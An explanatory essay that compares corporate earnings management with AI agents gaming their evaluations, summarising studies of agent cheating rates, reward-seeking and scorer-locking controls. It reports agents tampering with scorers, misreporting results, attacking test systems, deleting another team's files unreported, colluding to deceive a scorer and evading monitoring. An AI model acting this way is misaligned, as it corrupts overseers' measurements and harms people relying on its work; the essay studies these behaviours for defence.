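|---|---|---|
| Size of discretionary accruals | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Abnormal production costs | +0.8 (not significant) | +3.2 |
| Abnormal discretionary spending | +0.8 | −1.1 |

After 2002, firms had smaller discretionary accruals, unusually high production costs for their sales, and less discretionary spending. High production costs can come from overproduction or heavy discounts. The pattern remained after Cohen and colleagues controlled for economic growth, firm size and executive pay.

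They also looked at firms that had only just reached a target and so had probably managed their earnings. Among firms that barely avoided a loss, discretionary accruals averaged 7.3 percent of assets before the Act and 5.2 percent after it. Among firms that met analysts' forecasts or beat them by a cent or less, the average fell from 3.2 to 2.4 percent.

The paper's headline measure of real earnings management is less convincing because it simply adds abnormal cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending. A firm that cuts research therefore lowers the index, even though the cut suggests more real earnings management. Later studies subtract discretionary spending instead. The separate figures in the table avoid this problem and still show a switch. However, abnormal cash flow rose slightly after the Act, whereas discounts and overproduction would normally reduce it.

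It is also unclear whether the Act caused the change. Every firm in the sample faced it at the same time, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Investors and auditors had also become more watchful after Enron, and executives had seen others prosecuted. For these reasons, Cohen and colleagues do not credit the Act alone. This uncertainty matters less for predicting displacement, because prosecutions and watchful auditors also make accrual manipulation harder or riskier. An unrelated change in how firms produced or spent would be a bigger problem.

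### Which costs matter, and when the choice is made

The Sarbanes-Oxley comparison relies on one historical event. *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management* (Zang, 2012) instead uses differences between firms in the cost of each method. According to a summary by her university, HKUST, Zang studied 6,680 firm-years from 1987 to 2008 in which a firm had just met or beaten a target.

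Firms used more real earnings management when regulators watched their accounts closely, or when earlier accrual manipulation had left less room to adjust their accounts further. Firms with a short *operating cycle*, the time from buying inventory to collecting cash from customers, also used more of it, since they had fewer open accruals to adjust.

Firms relied more on accruals when distorting the business itself was expensive for them. These included weak competitors and firms in poor financial health, perhaps because they can't absorb the losses from bad business decisions. They also included firms with high tax rates. Cutting research raises taxable profit, but lowering a bad-debt estimate usually does not, so distorting the business costs those firms more in tax.

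The methods also differ in timing, because a manager has to cut research or overproduce during the year but can adjust the estimates behind accruals after it ends. Zang found that managers used fewer accruals when the real manipulation had raised earnings more than they needed, and more when it had raised them less.

The cost model gives the same result if the agent has to choose e and m first. Suppose it chooses e = 4 and m = 2 and plans to add b = 6, but bad luck then takes one unit off the record. Only alteration can still fill the gap, so b rises to 7 and the total cost rises from 72 to 85. An agent that could not make this last-minute correction would need to build a safety margin earlier, through extra achievement or extra distortion.

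Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, found further support for this order with a different method. They distinguished the two kinds of manipulation by how each reduces later earnings. A false estimate reverses through later accruals, while a cut in advertising loses later sales and so reduces cash flow.

They first compared 3,268 firm-years with a small rise in profit but no growth in sales against 19,597 with a small rise in profit and growing sales. The suspicious firms' later earnings were consistent with a combination of both methods. Among firms that just met or beat their fourth-quarter forecast, they found signs of accrual manipulation only. This would make sense if managers have little time to change the business in the last weeks of a quarter, but it is hard to reconcile with the executive survey, in which most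 respondents said they would cut spending at just that point. Managers may make such cuts, but too small or too rarely for the test to detect.

### Whether total manipulation falls

Displacement could be complete, leaving as much manipulation as before, or only partial. García Lara and colleagues tried to measure how complete it is by studying *conservatism*, the practice of requiring stronger evidence to record a gain than to record a loss. A conservative firm reports bad news early and has less freedom to overstate profit. They studied 38,968 US firm-years from 1991 to 2010 and sorted firms each year into ten groups by how conservative their accounts were.

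A firm five groups higher in conservatism had discretionary accruals that were 2.37 percent lower and a real earnings management score that was 3.84 percent higher. García Lara and colleagues also compared 6,193 suspicious firm-years, which had just reached a target, with 9,229 that had clearly missed or beaten one. The same five-group difference went with a 2.5 percent lower probability of being in the suspicious set. The researchers concluded that displacement was moderate and that conservatism reduced manipulation overall.

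Both results fit the model with a bonus. When alteration becomes harder, some agents give up on the target, so fewer records just reach it, while the agents who still pursue it use more distortion. But the overall conclusion depends on counting firms. A firm that reaches its target by cancelling valuable research counts the same as one that slightly lowered an estimate, even if the first does its owners far more harm. The test therefore provides evidence about how many agents still manipulate but does not measure h. Conservative firms may also differ from others in ways that the study's controls missed.

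### Firms that use both methods

Some studies seem to contradict displacement because they find the two methods rising together. Li (2017), in *Is there a Trade-Off between Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management?*, examined 6,097 firm-years at 1,089 US firms from 2005 to 2014. When chief executives received more of their pay in shares and options, their firms showed more of both kinds of manipulation. Li concluded that the two methods are complements.

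That conclusion goes too far. If the target in the cost model rises from 12 to 24, the agent moves from 4, 2 and 6 to 8, 4 and 12. Distortion and alteration both double because the agent needs more of everything, but locking the record would still push it from alteration to distortion. Li's comparison varies how much the executive gains from a higher number. A test of displacement has to vary the cost of one method while keeping the gain roughly the same.

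Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Accrual-based and real activity earnings management at the back door*, studied Chinese companies that had joined US stock markets by merging with a company already listed there. These firms used both methods more than other US-listed firms did, but still substituted one for the other, and tended to move toward real earnings management in the years after the merger.

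A more serious doubt is whether the measures capture manipulation at all. A firm can have an unusually large accrual because of an honest write-off, or an unusually small research budget because it lacks good projects. When Cohen and colleagues read the financial statements of 12 firms with very large discretionary accruals, more than half had big write-downs or restructuring charges. Gerakos and colleagues recount a broader objection by the accounting scholar Ray Ball, who considers the estimated amounts implausibly large. He asks how academics can find distortions with public data when auditors, who know much more and have good reason to look, apparently cannot.

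Ball's objection weakens estimates of how much manipulation there is. It weakens the evidence of switching less, provided the errors in those estimates stay about the same when the drawbacks of a method change. The errors may have changed in 2002, when many firms were recovering from a recession and writing off bad acquisitions. The direction of displacement therefore seems better supported than its size. Several research methods, including the survey, support the same direction, but none gives a figure that a designer could safely apply elsewhere.

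### The multitask model applied to AI agents

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In this *multitask model*, stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI agents but reports no experiments.

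They describe an agent's output by N qualities, such as correctness and readability, of which the evaluation covers only K. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N. Let wᵢ be the true value of quality i, rᵢ its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. The agent then acts as if quality i were worth

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it
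- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to divide between two equally valuable qualities, correctness and readability. The evaluation includes correctness at its true weight of 1 and ignores readability. With λ = 0.5, the agent treats correctness as worth 1 and readability as worth 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, the best division is five hours each, but the agent spends eight on correctness and two on readability. The total value is 4.24 instead of 4.47, about 5 percent less.

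Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, whenever an evaluation leaves out some quality and has any influence on the agent, the agent will put too little effort into that quality and the result will be worse than it could have been. The proof covers distortion but not alteration, because it assumes the agent cannot change the evaluation.

How inevitable this is depends on what counts as leaving a quality out. The agent neglects readability because it has no effect on the score, however many numbers the evaluation reports. In Wang and Huang's own model, a single overall score that gave every quality its true weight would lead the agent to divide its effort in the best way. This contradicts their argument that such a score leaves almost everything uncontrolled because one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. In practice, though, an evaluator that weighs everything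 correctly is probably beyond reach for most tasks.

They also propose a *distortion index* to predict before deployment which qualities an agent will neglect. The index is the value the agent acts on divided by the true value. In the example, it is 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. Such an index could be useful for AI systems because their designers can often calculate the weights in an automatic grader, while an employer can rarely do this for a human appraisal.

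The index works best for comparing one quality with another, because when total effort is fixed, whether a quality gets too little depends on how its index compares with the others. A value below 1 does not always mean too little effort, although the paper treats it that way even for a quality that the evaluation covers. If correctness had an evaluation weight of 0.9, its index would be 0.95, and the agent would still give it 7.8 of the ten hours, far more than five.

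### More tools and less coverage

Wang and Huang's second result is about agents with many tools, such as a web browser, a code editor and an email account. Each tool can go wrong by itself, and so can each pair of tools that work together. If every pair matters, an agent with T tools has at least T + T(T − 1)/2 qualities to check. That number grows roughly with the square of T, so the share of qualities that evaluation covers falls toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast.

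They go on to say that reward hacking must therefore become more severe without limit. The proof does not support this. It relies on distortion always growing as coverage falls, which their earlier result does not show, and a simple case contradicts it. Suppose an evaluation covers five qualities per tool, and otherwise keep the assumptions of the coding example:

| Tools | Qualities | Covered | Share covered | Value lost |
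|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

As coverage falls, the loss first rises and then shrinks. An agent in this model still cares somewhat about every quality, and an evaluation that covers very few of them has little influence on how the agent divides its effort. The loss could keep growing if the evaluation put more weight on each quality it covered as coverage fell, or if the agent cared about almost nothing else. Wang and Huang suggest a suitable experiment in which the same model gets more and more tools and researchers measure the qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

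### The conjecture about more capable agents

Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent goes beyond gaming the evaluation and degrades it by producing work that is harder to assess. For instance, a coding agent might write a program so intricate that the grader can no longer tell whether it is correct.

They argue from diminishing returns. An agent with few resources gains a lot from putting them into the work. As its resources grow, each further unit improves the work less, until the agent gains more by weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent leaves its principal worse off. They say the proof is incomplete because they have not shown in general that the advantage of weakening the evaluation keeps growing once it appears. The conjecture also assumes that evaluations cover no more, and perhaps less,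 of an agent's work as it becomes more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable.

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not cover an agent that rewrites test.py, because Wang and Huang exclude changes to the evaluator's code. The cost model does include such changes, and in it capability affects the agent's choice only by changing the relative costs of the methods. If a more capable agent finds all three methods half as costly, it still picks 4, 2 and 6 to reach the target. If only alteration becomes half as costly, it picks about 2.7, 1.3 and 8, and achievement falls by a third. To predict what a new model will do, a designer would therefore need to know whether it has improved more at the task or at changing the record.

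## Finding out how often AI agents fake or alter their results

Anyone who can run a new AI model can give it many tasks, leave it a way to cheat, and count how often it does, even though few people outside an AI company can tell how easily the model could alter its record. Several organizations published such counts in 2026. The rates range from under 1 percent to over 60 percent, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests count different things.

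### Gray Swan's tests on ordinary tasks

The widest range comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026. One test gives agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

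| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

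Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. Only the first is clearly a change to the record alone. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent gamed the measure, but the record was accurate because the space had been freed. These rates are therefore too high for someone who mainly worries about altered score files, who would need a breakdown by type of cheating.

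Each model ran 25 scenarios five times, for a total of about 125 runs, so 0.8 percent is roughly one run. Even a model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could have a true rate of up to about 2.4 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Gray Swan gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The order of the best few models therefore means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

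### The UK government's cybersecurity tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill and published the results in July 2026. In these tests, the agent must break into a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. Because the task itself involves hacking, the rules limit which systems the agent may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the machine that runs the test.

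Each of the five models cheated in some of its 475 runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for the fifth model. With this many runs, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance.

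These rates count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. They are lower bounds because AISI used another AI model to read the runs, and it may have missed some cases. AISI reviews runs by hand before it publishes a capability score, and to its knowledge no successful cheat has inflated a published score.

When AISI asked the models about their behavior afterwards, they did not reliably admit to cheating. They called the behavior wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed. AISI accepts that some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6 Astra's use of a chess engine.

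In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The case suggests that designers should check that every task has an honest solution, since an agent facing an impossible task can improve its record only by cheating.

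More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability. Five models from two companies are too few to settle this, but the result fits the cost model, in which capability by itself does not favor cheating.

### Why rates from different tests cannot be compared

A single set of runs can produce several cheating rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of runs but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 15.4 percent of all runs and 37.1 percent of passes (15.4 / 41.5). The models also tried to cheat in some runs that they failed.

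Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found very little cheating. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported it in 0.3 percent of its Cybench logs, and another team reported it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. But NIST looked only for agents that solved the task with an answer found online, and identified three cases by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis also counted agents that read the flag from the testing system's files, and the models were newer. Much of the difference between 0.3 percent and 37.1 percent may come from the definition and from dividing by passes instead of logs, so the two figures don't establish that cheating grew more than a hundredfold.

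Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test system, a small case of displacement. Four models cheated more after a warning, but that result is weak because each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions, so one extra cheat raises its rate by more than 4 percentage points.

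Agents can also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports on 20,111 agents, built on six models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. The agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the record was empty, 33 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat as a team.

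Cheating rates can also depend on how hard the task is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested agents that use tools, and some models that hardly ever cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The low rates on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks may therefore not hold for tasks that a model can barely do.

Models can rank differently from one evaluation to another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same agent software. In AISI's tests, the same model cheated less often than GPT-5.4.

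Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early report of this behavior in leading models, describes a programming task in which the agent often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the model seemed to have learned the habit by cheating in training, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was cheating. Under the causal test, the attempt could not have changed the record, but it is still useful evidence of what the agent would do if the answers were there.

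### Estimating the rate for a particular agent

A published cheating rate describes only the test that produced it, so someone who plans to use an agent should measure the rate on their own kind of task, with the same tools, instructions and teammates the agent will have in actual use. They also need to decide beforehand which actions count as cheating.

Cheating is easier to count if the tester plants opportunities for it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts that a program can detect to a well-known set of programming and command-line tasks. The software records when an agent takes one, so nobody has to read the run to judge it. This method counts only the planted shortcuts, and an agent that ignores an obvious one might still find another that the tester never thought of.

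If an agent never cheats in n independent runs, its true rate of cheating is probably below 3/n, so a tester needs about 300 runs without a single cheat to be fairly confident that the rate is under 1 percent. Using many different tasks is more informative than repeating a few many times, because an agent tends to behave similarly on repeats of the same task.

For someone judging a reported success, the more useful figure is the share of successes that are false. Let s be the share of tasks the agent completes honestly and c the share it passes by cheating. The share of false successes is then

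c / (s + c).

Suppose an agent cheats its way to a pass on 2 percent of tasks. If it completes 80 percent honestly, 2 of every 82 successes are false, or about 2.4 percent. If the tasks are so hard that the agent completes only 5 percent honestly, 2 of every 7 are false, or about 29 percent. The agent cheats equally often in both cases, but its reported successes are much less trustworthy on the hard tasks.

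Even an agent that cheats in only 0.8 percent of runs has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs, if the runs are independent. They may not be independent if agents can communicate with each other. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test, exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

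Few rates are available yet from agents doing real work. In one project, Anthropic used AI agents to look for ways to correct faults in other models' behavior. It then had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work, and found cheating attempts in 39, or 2.4 percent. Known methods included copying the test answers from a remote server and reporting only the best results. Anthropic thinks the check caught most of the cheating, because the agents' attempts still tend to show in their written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for later models.

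User complaints show what kinds of misbehavior people notice, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many tasks went well and produced no post. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from public posts, of which 87 concern faked metrics and 45 concern tampering with tests. Faked metrics are also easy to miss, so they probably go unreported more often than something like a deleted file.

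### Agents that edited scores and books

Most of these counts mix altered records with other kinds of cheating. Some experiments deal with the record itself.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with built-in loopholes. In one, the model submitted its code in a JSON object, a text format with named fields, one of which held the score. Models consistently learned to exploit weaknesses in this system, for instance by changing the score field without solving the task. In another, the model answered questions and reported whether its answers were correct. When audits were rare, models learned to claim that every answer was correct.

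Nobody had told the models to cheat. In the self-grading game, they first made a false claim by chance, were rewarded for it, and then made such claims more often. Models that had learned one trick found others faster, and a "student" model trained on the output of a cheating "teacher" also cheated more. Cheating often increased while the model was getting better at the real task, so a developer who watched only the score could mistake the cheating for progress.

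The IBM experiments show what training can produce when it rewards exploiting a loophole, but they provide little evidence of how often a model on the market would edit a score. They extend a 2024 study in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic examined, in a controlled setting, how simple ways of gaming a task could develop into more serious behavior such as reward tampering. The IBM experiments suggest that a model can learn to tamper without first learning milder tricks if it can edit the score field from the start.

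AccountingBench (2025), a test by the company Penrose, required models to close a business's books. Some tried to pass the validation checks by making improper entries. Such an entry can make two balances agree without changing the business's cash or debts, so, like the false bad-debt estimate, it changes only the record.

### Whether trained agents pursue the reward

A manager who enters a false estimate usually knows that the bonus depends on it, but an AI agent that cheats may not be seeking its reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a model can learn to act in ways that score well without having any concept of reward. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there.

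A coding agent may skip difficult tests out of habit because skipping them scored well in training. Another may work out what its grader checks and skip the same tests to satisfy it. If skipping became impossible, the first agent would probably just fail, while the second would look for another way to satisfy the grader. Displacement, where blocking one form of cheating leads to another, is therefore a greater danger with the second kind of agent.

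Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to tell the two apart. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Watching the model work is not enough, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's wishes behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. So the researchers changed the model's beliefs, in five steps:

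1. They picked two ways of writing code that are equally good. A Python programmer can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a one-line form called a comprehension.
2. They had an AI model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader prefers comprehensions and the users prefer loops. The documents covered only what each party prefers, never how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply copy an example.
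3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.
5. They subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sides with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero.

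The experiment needs users whose preference opposes the grader's. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and the results were useless. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please the users. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences rules out this explanation. The researchers also trained the beliefs into the model instead of just stating them in the instructions, because a model might not believe a strange claim in its instructions, or might recognize it as a test and act accordingly.

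To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or the developer. On short programming tasks, the gap pointed to the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favored the grader. They may be right, but the method still has not been shown to reliably recognize a model that tries to please users.

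They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew as training went on, though the growth was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. Gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little.

The most striking result concerns honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it could not finish the task without it. This time the documents set finishing the task at any cost against honesty:

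| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so the new beliefs mainly made it honest when it thought honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

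These results are consistent with Turner's argument, which was only that trained agents need not pursue reward. But they make it hard to assume that a model's cheating is only habit, because a habit of breaking promises should not nearly disappear when the model's beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether such a model values reward for its own sake or wants a good score for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining. That question matters less to someone designing a success measure than the fact that the model's behavior depends on what it believes about the grader.

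In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 of the company's real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. The model became strongly focused on getting high scores. In simulations, it would tamper with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring in order to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave this way to the same degree.

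The comparison with the earlier version suggests that the training was the cause. The case is extreme, since the 80 flawed environments were chosen on purpose, but ordinary training contains some of the same flaws. When Anthropic froze and reviewed its environments in April 2026, it flagged over 10 percent of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one.

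A reward-seeking model will not necessarily alter its record. If it can satisfy the grader only by doing the work, it has reason to do the work, and it may perform very well for as long as the grader is accurate. Højmark and colleagues also found that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur together. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favor, against 33 for the original. A developer who finds an agent cheating in one way should therefore be slow to assume that blocking that method will be enough.

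## Keeping the agent from writing the record

The simplest way to stop an agent from changing its record is to take away its access. Companies do this with employees through *segregation of duties*, in which one person authorizes a transaction, a second holds the asset, and a third records the transaction.

Suppose a salesperson wants credit for a $100,000 sale that never happened. The credit manager has to approve the customer, the warehouse has to sign for the goods it ships, and the bookkeeper records the sale only when the approval and the shipping record match. The salesperson therefore needs an accomplice in the warehouse, and possibly others. If each of three people would go along with a false entry one time in ten, and each decided independently, all three would agree only one time in a thousand. But their decisions are no longer independent if all three answer to the same boss and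 that boss wants the entry.

Segregation of duties protects records of transactions better than it protects estimates. When a manager enters $2,000 for bad debts instead of $10,000, no goods or cash move, so nobody else has a document that contradicts the entry. The firm can require a second signature, but the second signer then has to evaluate the manager's estimate, usually with less information than the manager had.

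### Evidence from companies with weak controls

A *material weakness* is a flaw in a firm's controls serious enough that a large error in its accounts could go unnoticed. US firms have disclosed these weaknesses since August 2002, when Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect (Ge and McVay, 2005). Researchers can therefore compare firms that report weak controls with firms that don't.

Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Accruals quality and internal control over financial reporting*, studied 705 firms that disclosed at least one material weakness. These firms generally estimated their accruals poorly, and the expected cash often failed to arrive, which could mean manipulation or honest mistakes. *The effect of SOX internal control deficiencies and their remediation* (2008), by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues, found that firms with control problems had larger abnormal accruals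 in both directions. This points toward mistakes, because managers who wanted to inflate profit would mostly push accruals upward.

Weak controls may not cause the bad estimates. In a companion paper, *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007) studied 779 firms with material weaknesses and found that these firms tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker, more complex, growing rapidly or restructuring. A young firm has little history to show which customers pay, so it might misjudge its bad debts even with excellent controls. A firm in financial trouble also has more reason to manipulate its accounts.

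Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tried to address both problems by studying fraud by top managers instead of poor estimates, and by matching each firm that had a material weakness with a similar firm that had none. Fraud later came to light at 2.49 percent of the firms with weaknesses and 0.92 percent of the others. Because disclosing a weakness might itself have prompted an investigation, they also left out cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the disclosed weakness, and the link remained. Matching can only remove differences that researchers can measure, so the study is better evidence than a plain comparison but doesn't prove that weak controls cause fraud.

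They also asked how weak controls might lead to fraud, and compared three explanations:

- A weakness in one account lets managers falsify that account. Only five frauds fitted this pattern.
- A weakness across the whole firm, such as a poor internal audit department, lets managers falsify anything. These weaknesses accounted for the entire link.
- Weak controls are only a sign of dishonest managers. In that case they should also predict frauds that begin later, but they predicted only frauds that were under way while the controls were weak.

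Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), the published version of the paper, again links fraud to weaknesses across the firm and not to those in a single process. The results therefore give little reason to think that segregating duties account by account prevents fraud by a chief executive or finance chief. It may still prevent mistakes and theft by junior staff, which the study did not examine.

### Four levels of access for an AI agent

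Researchers can run the same software with and without a control, which nobody can do with a company. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had AI agents improve a machine-learning model and varied what the agents could access. The three tasks were to predict credit risk, classify images and tell whether a sentence was positive or negative.

A developer normally tests such a model on examples it has not seen in training. An agent can raise the score dishonestly by altering the program that computes it, or by letting the model train on the test examples and their answers. The second method leaves that program intact, but the score no longer measures how well the model handles new examples.

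Each run went through the same steps:

1. The software made a fresh copy of the task files.
2. The agent proposed changes to the code, and the software applied them.
3. The software trained and tested the model, and logged which files the training program read.
4. It compared the reported score with a reference score and checked whether the agent had altered the scorer.

Atinafu and Cohen tested this at four levels of access. At the two levels that locked the scorer, the agent could still edit its own copy, but the score came from a clean copy stored elsewhere. They used scripted agents, which always tried both dishonest methods, and natural agents, which were told only to improve the score.

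| What the agent could reach | Scripted agent alters the score | Scripted agent uses leaked answers | Natural agents cheat successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer and answers | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Answers only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Scorer only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted agent cheated in every run when only one lock was in place, using leaked answers if the scorer was locked and altering the scorer if the answers were locked. Using both locks stopped the cheating in all 120 runs for each of two language models.

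The natural agents tried to alter the scorer in half of their runs, but never succeeded when the score came from a clean copy. They never trained on the test answers, even when the scorer was locked and the answers were open, so this experiment shows no displacement. It is odd that the rate of attempts was exactly one half for both models. The rate combines two differently designed agents, and would also be one half if one design always edited the scorer and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen also count any change to the scoring script as an attempt, regardless of the agent's intent.

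The two models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and far weaker than the agents companies now use, so we can't infer much about current models from the 50 percent rate. The clean copy should also work against stronger agents if they can't reach it, but the experiment did not test that. It excluded attacks on the operating system, and its log could miss files the agent read through a separate program.

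Locking the scorer also increased the natural agents' median running time by about 25 to 31 percent. For a control agent that changed nothing, both locks together added only about 2 percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the natural agents' more frequent evaluations, each of which required extra checks.

A mismatch between two scores is not enough to prove cheating. When the scorer was open, the control agent's reported and reference scores disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other, although the agent had done nothing. Atinafu and Cohen labeled these runs inconclusive and counted a run as cheating only if there was direct evidence of tampering or leaked answers.

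### How much each lock contributes

Stronger models provide a better test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on longer tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs. Its author, Kunvar Thaman, compared an ordinary test environment with one that had four protections, and also tried each protection alone:

| Protection | Runs with cheating |
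|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random changes to file names or intermediate values | 5.2% |
| Recomputing the result of each step | 4.4% |
| Limiting which files the agent can read | 4.1% |
| Running the scorer outside the agent's environment, with strict checks on its input | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The four protections together lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent of the original rate. No single protection removed half of the cheating. Each one lowered the total rate while the other ways to cheat stayed open, so the agents it blocked cannot all have switched to another way.

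Some agents may have switched to another path when only one was closed. If each protection removed the same share of the cheating whatever else was in place, 1.3 percent would remain with all four. The actual figure is 0.8 percent, a little lower, as one would expect if some agents had switched. But the gap is small and may be chance.

The protections hardly affected honest performance. Agents completed 83.2 percent of tasks correctly without them and 82.8 percent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. An agent that copied a correct answer counted as both correct and cheating, so many of the agents that would have cheated must have been able to do the work. In one task, o3 copied answers from a file that the designers had left nearby, but it solved the task when the file was removed.

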